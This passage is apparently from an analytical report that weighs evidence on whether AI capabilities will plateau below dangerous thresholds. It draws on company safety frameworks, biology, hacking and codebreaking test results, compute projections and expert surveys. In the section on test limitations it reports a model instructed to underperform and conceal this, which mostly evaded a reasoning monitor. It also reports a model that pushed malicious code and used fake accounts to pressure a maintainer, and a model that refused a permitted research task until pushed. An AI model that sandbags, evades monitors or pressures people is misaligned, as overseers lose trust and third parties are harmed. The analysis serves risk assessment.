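This kind of lag has a precedent. OpenAI's agents now have horizons on real work of roughly two hours at 50% success and 12 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is similar to GPT-5's on METR's tasks in August 2025, and the 80% horizon is about half as long as GPT-5's. The agents therefore do nearly as well on real research in late 2026 as the best models did on tidy tests a little over a year earlier.

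The lag may not shrink, because companies can train models on millions of problems that a computer can mark, while real research gives slower and less reliable feedback. A lasting lag would delay the point at which AI can run a research programme without people, but it would do less to keep AI below the other danger thresholds. A company needs an agent to be right at least 80% of the time before it can leave important work unsupervised, but an attacker can often fail and try again. If each attempt had a 46% chance of success, an attacker would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 46%.

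Better evidence for a ceiling would be a kind of work that people still do well but on which models stop improving for several generations. Work on OpenAI's inference software is a good candidate. If the failure rate there stayed near 75% through 2027 and 2028, despite deliberate attempts to lower it, that would be the first real sign of a ceiling from inside a company.

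## Tests of whether dangerous capability has been reached

AI companies have written down their own estimates of the danger threshold D and test their major models against them. If the ceiling hypothesis is right, models should come close to these levels but never reach them.

### How the companies define danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets thresholds for weapons and AI research.

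| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need |
| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a goal | None |
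| AI research | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Fully automates research, or produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or causes "dramatic acceleration" |

A hardened system is one with strong extra protections, such as an up-to-date web browser. Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers the same three areas. Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches those levels.

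Anthropic has no entry for cyberattack, which means leading companies disagree about what counts as catastrophic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds it odd to leave them out. Someone who agrees with Anthropic could dismiss the evidence on hacking below as irrelevant to D.

No test directly measures whether a model meets any of these definitions. OpenAI chooses tests of skills that an attacker would need, sets an "indicative threshold" for each, and adds expert judgment. An internal group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests would be conclusive. Both companies sometimes apply safeguards because they can't rule out that a model has reached a level, so a declaration doesn't always mean they found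 that it had.

### What they have declared since 2025

| Date | Model | The company's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies stricter weapons safeguards without being sure they are needed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below Anthropic's AI-research threshold, but ruling it out is getting harder |
| February 2026 | An OpenAI model | The first that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity |
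| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past the known-weapons threshold |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as past the known-weapons threshold, short of the new-weapons one |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI can't rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's models | "May imminently meet" the AI-research threshold |

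The first entry comes from gentic.news and the April entry from *CB Threat Models*, notes on Anthropic's tests. The rest come from the companies or from people quoting them. The levels have risen in all three areas, but the evidence behind them varies widely.

### Biology

OpenAI rates Astra High in biology. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the four tests behind that rating, all on laboratory work. For three of them, the indicative threshold is a score that only about a fifth of the experts tested could beat. For the fourth, a test of practical knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

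| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained not to answer may still know the answer. This is sensible for estimating an upper bound, but it determines the result of the third test, in which Astra declined or only partly answered at least 16 of 60 questions. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that studies of people working in real laboratories might change it.

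The companies' best published evidence for a ceiling comes from the four tests for the Critical level. The model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments, as a stand-in for the skill of designing something new. Astra missed the threshold on all four. Three of its scores can be compared with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two were almost the same, going from 0.529 to 0.528 (threshold 0.60) and from 0.43 to 0.45 (threshold 0.75), while the third rose from 0.30 to 0.40 (threshold 0.60).

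The two models are only a few months apart, though, and OpenAI based most of these thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. The non-profit SecureBio also saw clear progress on longer biological tasks. When it asked the models to rebuild published biological AI systems, Astra reached 83% of the original performance and Sol 69%. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of the new-weapons threshold, but said this was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

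Models could therefore still level off just below the ability to design new pathogens. That would not be enough to make the hypothesis true if they can already help novices with known pathogens, because safety depends on staying below the lowest dangerous threshold.

### Cyberattack

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis is in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed that Astra had reached this level 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September but restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

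In the most realistic test, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. The flaws it used were previously unknown, and OpenAI reported them to the developers.

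The next table compares Astra with Sol. The security company Irregular ran the first two tests and OpenAI ran the others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (10) | 6 | 9 |
| Breaking through software like that used inside OpenAI (22) | 1 | 10 |
| Analysing programs without their source code, four attempts | 69% | 99% |

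These are large gains for a few months, and they show no sign that models are levelling off. Some scores are less impressive than they look. Astra got 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with another from its training data. OpenAI then built a test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

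Irregular's results also give a reason for doubt, because it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's results may differ because its experts chose different targets or gave the model more time. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and the company has publicly described only one browser and one operating system, so outsiders can't confirm that Astra meets the whole definition.

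However, D could lie well below that definition, because many hospitals and water plants are easier targets than an up-to-date browser. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August that such organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. This warning is a forecast from companies that sell AI and security products, so it is much weaker evidence than a record of actual damage.

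The Chinese company Moonshot tried to create a ceiling deliberately by leaving dangerous material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model, which had scored 33%. Most of the improvement apparently came from general skills, such as programming, that a company can't remove without ruining the product. Moonshot has also made the model available to download, so it can't monitor what people do with it or stop them from training it further.

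### Codebreaking

Hacking usually exploits mistakes in a program's code. In 2026, language models also began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption itself.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK is meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature methods. It had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

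The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Wetmore (2026) points out in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it, so the review process worked as intended.

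HAWK was one of several successes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in a test of 191 codebreaking tasks. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice that day.

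Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are not affected, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

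Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. That seems right, but the seriousness of the weaknesses is hard to judge because the companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. The finding does not rest only on the companies' word, since The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers it new and valid.

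Cryptographers have spent decades looking for flaws in the methods that protect the internet, and two companies found new ones within months of each other. This is evidence against a ceiling on model capability at the level of existing human knowledge. It doesn't show that a model has crossed D, since a weakness can be important to mathematicians and still be impractical to exploit.

### AI research

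Anthropic's threshold for AI research has the most exact definition, and it is the one that recent evidence comes closest to testing. "Dramatic acceleration" has two conditions:

1. AI capabilities overall improve at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
2. The automation of research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of this, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even more acceleration.

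Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

Anthropic's judgments have shifted quickly. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but found that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". In April, according to the notes in *Section 2*, Anthropic saw faster progress than before but attributed it to human researchers. In August it still called the risk low, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that its best tests had saturated. In its November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

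Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on METR's finding that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The second condition is probably easy to meet, because it only has to be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Whether Anthropic meets the first is less clear. METR's estimate is uncertain, and it compares the current pace with the average over an earlier period, while Anthropic's definition uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, then double the average is only 1.67 times the fastest rate. Cotra may well be right, but the public evidence puts Anthropic close to the threshold and doesn't show whether it has crossed it. The filing doesn't settle the question either, because companies about to sell shares have good legal reasons to disclose risks that may never materialise.

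The other companies report less. OpenAI places Astra below High in this area. On one of its tests, Astra solved 32 of 41 real problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, still below the company's indicative threshold. Google sees no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

### What the tests can get wrong

Sceptics can fairly object that success in a test does not mean success in the world. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how far benchmark results translate into real productivity in AI research. The objection applies at least as much to crime. Hacking tests usually have no defenders watching for intruders, and mistakes carry no penalty. Irregular's shorter challenges suggest how much this matters, since Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated attacks on networks but avoided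 detection only 52% of the time. Similarly, a high score on virology questions does not show that a novice could do the work, which takes equipment, materials and practice.

Tests can also underestimate a model. While looking for weaknesses in another cipher, Claude at first refused to work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. It found an improved attack on a simplified version only after a researcher insisted that it keep looking. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, the model would have seemed incapable of finding that attack.

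Models might hide their abilities. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. A model that can do this when instructed won't necessarily do it unprompted, but the result makes a low score on a future test weaker evidence of a ceiling on capability.

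People can also still be in control after a model crosses one threshold. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, even though it often recognised that attacking would be harmful when asked separately.

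Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". It was real misconduct against a stranger, which is worse than anything a purely simulated test can show. But it was far from loss of control in the sense used here, because people could still stop the model, investigate what it had done and train its successors differently. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

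### Why the threshold moves

The discussion so far has treated the dangerous level of capability, D, as fixed, but it changes over time. If D falls, a model can become dangerous without improving, so the hypothesis holds only if C\* is below the lowest value that D ever takes.

Price is the simplest example. Suppose each attempt by an AI agent to break into a particular target has an independent 1% chance of success. The table shows what happens as the price of an attempt falls and the attacker's budget stays the same.

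| Price of an attempt | Attempts the attacker can afford | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | 30 | 26% |
| One third | 90 | 60% |
| One ninth | 270 | 93% |

The agent is equally capable in every row. Assuming the same price per token for both models, Irregular estimated that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. The whole saving in that estimate came from Astra being a better model, but cheaper chips and more efficient software can also lower the cost of running an old model.

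Running more copies of a model adds attempts and also lets the copies check one another. One of the Claude agents working on HAWK dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and a second agent showed how to make it work. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra could use up to 64 helpers.

Better tools lower the threshold too. A language model can't handle a test tube, but it could do much more with an automated laboratory, which is why OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers models connected to equipment. The tools may arrive years after the model, so a company that tests a model only at release can't be sure the result will stay true.

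Defences can move D in either direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic's models were no more capable in those chats than in others, but one of the main barriers to misuse was missing. Chan and colleagues argue that it matters a lot whether defensive abilities arrive before the offensive ones they are meant to counter. A developer can find a flaw with the same model an attacker would use, then fix it for all users.

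In cryptography, this can work in the defenders' favour. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its old encryption with new methods. The replacement will raise D for attacks that depend on the old weaknesses, but only for organisations that complete it. A hospital that keeps its old equipment for another ten years could be vulnerable to a model that poses no threat to Anthropic or OpenAI.

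## Projections of computing power, data and money

If the danger threshold D can fall while the models stay the same, a plateau protects people only if it comes early and lasts. The obvious possible causes of a plateau are shortages of what companies need more of for each new generation, such as chips, electricity, text, practice problems and money.

### Chips and the companies' share of them

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives most of the current growth rates. The figure for data centres comes from Epoch AI's finding that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

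| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a leading language model | 5-fold |
| Cost of training it | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold |

Training compute has been growing twice as fast as chip sales, which can't go on forever. Companies have kept up this pace partly by training for longer and partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

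Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to run out. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money. On the current trend, companies would reach that limit around 2027. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster.

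Frontier labs can keep increasing their share of AI chips for a few more years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply, which was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

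To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled annually, it would be $16 trillion in 2031. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

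A slowdown in the growth of computing power within several years is therefore quite likely, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall". Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled, from 50 units to 150, and spending then stops growing. Chips keep getting better value, so the same money buys 149 units in the first year, 222 in the second and 331 in the third. If no chips wear out, the stock still grows more than fivefold in three years.

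### Construction, electricity and earlier forecasts

Earlier projections mostly concerned whether the growth could last until 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* considered electricity, chip manufacturing, data and delays in the training process, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Reaching the projected size would require a 400-fold increase, which would take a little under four years at the current rate, so the projection could still prove correct.

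Companies publish little about their largest training runs, so it is hard to tell whether they are keeping to that schedule. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it made rapid progress that year with runs smaller than Grok 4's. This suggests that the size of a run matters less than the forecasters assumed.

Epoch AI was more pessimistic in its 2025 forecast, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. It argued that investors want to see results before they pay for the next expansion, and that bigger expansions take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of waiting, which would delay the first trillion-dollar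 cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. The forecast started from OpenAI's spending on computing power, which was then growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in November 2026 at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Some construction has also gone faster than expected. The 2025 forecast had Meta's Hyperion data centre opening in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the equivalent of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2028. However, the longest delays in the forecast apply to projects of around $300 billion, so the slowdown may still come later than predicted.

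OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year, OpenAI alone would need over 150 gigawatts by the end of 2029, roughly a third of average US electricity use. OpenAI plans for a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027, which already implies slower growth. Better chips partly offset this slowdown because they do more computing per watt.

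Local opposition could limit data-centre construction more than engineering does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Companies can build elsewhere, but probably more slowly or at a higher price.

### Text and practice problems

Text is the input closest to a fixed stock, because people write a limited amount of it. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, the ideal amount of training text grows with the square root of training compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations with Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters would need about 800 trillion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

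*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, says the supply of training text is "plausibly in some trouble" for models trained with 2026 levels of compute, and probably in a lot of trouble by 2028 to 2030. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* considers this shortage together with the limits on chips. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so an increase like the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Models would also have no fresh supply of human text during that period.

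A shortage of text should first show up as slower improvement in pretraining, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026. This makes it unlikely that a shortage of text was already holding back the leading companies that year, though it doesn't refute a forecast about 2028.

Reinforcement learning requires practice tasks rather than text. Companies can generate mathematics and programming problems in enormous numbers, but practice tasks for messier work are harder to obtain. In Cotra and Narayanan's conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that the slow pace of real-world experience also affects training, because an AI system often has to learn unusual cases inside real organisations, where people may not want to be experimented on.

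Cotra replies that skills might transfer from games, code and simulations, where AI can practice easily. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer of this kind would be evidence against a speed limit. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI got much better at hacking real software, but in November Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including the two that led its capabilities index, and none met its standard for an employee.

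A lack of realistic practice probably slows AI down at ordinary jobs, but it is a weaker safeguard against misuse. Narayanan notes that agents do worst where errors are expensive, such as shopping for someone, and a criminal may not care much about errors. Cotra adds that AI will reach every workplace only once the most cautious users adopt it, whereas a single reckless user could cause a first catastrophe.

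### From less computing power to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a shortage of computing power would delay progress. Their model has four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. They argue that the relationship is a power law, so the horizon is proportional to (A·C)^γ. They estimate γ at about 0.45.
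2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power E. The rate of improvement, dA/dt, is proportional to A^(1−β)·E^λ, where β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help.
3. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.
4. If C and E both grow in line with the company's total computing power for research and training, the growth rate of the horizon is γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of that total.

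The multiplier is roughly 0.9 when λ/β is about 0.95, an estimate taken from other work on OpenAI. Horizons therefore grow almost as fast as computing power, as they did between 2019 and 2025. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of horizons.

The model leaves out research labour, so by assumption AI researchers can't set off an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers barely changes the result. Halving the growth of computing power then slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The power law is a bigger concern. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. The power law fitted fairly well, with some levelling off among the largest models.

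They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. On that basis, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More difficult milestones are delayed further because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If growth halves, a milestone expected one year after the slowdown begins arrives one year late, and one expected five years after it arrives five years late. If the levelling off in the test was real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

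These delays are long, but none of them implies a limit on progress. Even if computing power stopped growing, algorithms in this model would keep improving without an upper limit, as they do in the growth models with a strict compute bottleneck.

The forecast also went out of date quickly. It started from horizons that doubled every seven months, but by November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so the fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth has not held there. The next table still applies the proportional rule to the newer figures. It starts from a horizon of 27 hours and assumes that 3.6-month doublings go with fivefold growth in computing power.

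| Growth in computing power | Doubling time of horizons | Until a working month (167 hours) | Until a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year (current trend) | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold (as fast as chip sales) | 6.3 months | 17 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold (spending stops growing) | 14.5 months | 3.2 years | 7.5 years |

If the current pace lasts, models reach the one-month horizon in 2027, before the slowdown that was expected to delay it. Even in the worst case here, in which investors never raise their spending again, models reach a one-year horizon in about 2034.

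### A gain that companies can make only once

The argument that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending doesn't depend on a shortage of any input. It could hold even if, for example, total training compute quadrupled every year.

| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
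| 1 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 40-fold |
| 2 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% | 20-fold |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 50% | 4-fold |

If the fast growth in the middle rows sped up progress, progress should slow once the share stops rising. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this slowdown would begin that year and that horizons would again double every seven months in 2027. One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their old growth rate after OpenAI's o3. Horizons at 50% success showed no such change.

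The predicted slowdown has not happened so far. METR's November estimate shows none, and Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that don't reason gained only 6 points a year.

The argument may still be sound, because something else could have taken over just as the gains from reinforcement learning began to fade. OpenAI's faster pretraining progress and AI's help with research are two candidates. The post's guess was that companies would need models with horizons of about six months, expected in early 2028, to make their research roughly twice as fast. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic reached about that level in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of 27 hours.

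A one-off speed-up also has a lasting effect. Two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of 7-month doublings would. Progress may then return to its old speed, but it will remain about two years ahead of the old schedule.

### The cost of longer reasoning

A related reason to expect a slowdown, according to Ord, is that much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer. A company pays for training once, but it pays for reasoning every time somebody uses the model. If longer reasoning is the main source of the gains, they will get increasingly expensive to use, and according to *METR Time Horizons* progress would soon fall back to its pace before 2024. Ord has also asked whether the costs of AI agents are rising exponentially along with their time horizons.

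Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $1, each doubling of the task's length quadruples the cost, and a person charges $100 an hour. The agent costs a hundredth as much as the person for the one-hour task, the same for a 100-hour task, and more for anything longer. A chart of time horizons would keep rising past 100 hours even though hardly anyone would have a reason to use the agent for tasks that long.

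Spending inside OpenAI gives Ord's concern some support. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the dollar value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month. Some researchers already use $23,000 worth a day, and six more doublings would bring that to almost $1.5 million. But spending can also rise because agents have become useful for more work. Agents are getting cheaper to run, too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

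Cost is more likely to hold back ordinary businesses than a determined attacker. Finding the flaw in HAWK cost about $100,000, which is a lot for a student but very little for a government. Because prices fall over time, high costs mostly delay the crossing of D.

### The AI100 panel's verdict

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the November 2026 panel concluded that building AI with ever more compute and data produced the main advances of the past five years, but "is running into data and compute constraints". Toby Walsh, who made the argument about shrinking gains, is one of the panel's 12 members.

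The reasons, as Constantin summarises them, are that new, high-quality data is running short and computing power for the leading models costs too much. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't show up in economic statistics or in companies' returns.

The panel is right that costs can't keep rising at this rate. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of training a model would go from $1 billion today to about $150 billion in four years. But the 2026 measurements don't yet show the constraints slowing growth. Training compute, chip sales, spending and time horizons all kept growing fast.

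The panel's verdict is also about one method, scaling, and does not imply a low ceiling on capability. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over from sheer scale. It says that if the current pace is sustained, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

The panel's point about money deserves the most weight, because investors can change their minds much faster than the world can run out of chips. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* named investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for the trends to break before 2030. But a crash might slow the growth of compute less than people expect. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that a burst bubble could leave models in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have. The projected increase by then is 200- to 400-fold,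 or roughly threefold a year, so losing a factor of three would delay growth by about one year.

### A plateau by decision

Epoch AI lists tight regulation and investor sentiment among the factors that could affect scaling, and a deliberate halt is perhaps the simplest way to flatten the curve. Pachocki proposes a shared standard based on log-perplexity, which might require extra safety tests before anyone trains a model past an agreed level. MIRI wants a government halt, which would go much further.

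Even some people who doubt the more dramatic risks can imagine supporting a pause. Cotra asked Narayanan what should happen if a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather control the materials and check who buys them, but he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and no freely available model was equally capable.

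A successful halt would produce the same curve that the ceiling hypothesis predicts, with capability rising towards D and flattening below it. People would have chosen the stopping point because of the danger, so its position would not be the coincidence that makes the ceiling hypothesis hard to believe. But the flattening would not be evidence of a natural ceiling, and anyone who mistook it for one might conclude that the rules were unnecessary and lift them.

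A halt would also get harder to maintain. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year and chips kept providing 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, the cost of training a given model would fall by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A forbidden model that cost $1 billion to train at the start would cost about $11 million three years later, which far more companies and some criminals could afford. The rules would therefore have to either tighten every year or cover research on algorithms and sales of chips as well as the largest training runs.

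## Expert surveys, forecasts and their record

Investors and governments decide whether to fund AI or halt it based partly on what they expect it to do. Many of those expectations come from surveys of researchers and from forecasters who publish predicted dates. None of the survey questions below is about whether language models will stop just short of danger, so the answers are only indirect evidence about the ceiling hypothesis.

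### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. The survey accompanied a study of the field's direction by 24 experienced researchers, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who responded, about a fifth were students, and 67% worked mainly in universities.

One survey question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" is to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is roughly as capable as people in all areas. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) attributes this figure to all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose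 reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably describes a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

A researcher who expects AGI within two years from a new training method could still have answered "very unlikely", because the question was about scaling up existing methods. It is also unclear whether the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, then about six months old, counted as a current approach. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The 2026 proofs combined language models with Lean, a symbolic system, so they may partly support that view.

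People can also doubt that current methods will lead to AGI without believing that AI will stay safe. The panel's chapter on ethics and safety calls for immediate attention to AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons. It cites a system for designing molecules that was nowhere near AGI but produced highly toxic ones once somebody reversed its objective.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

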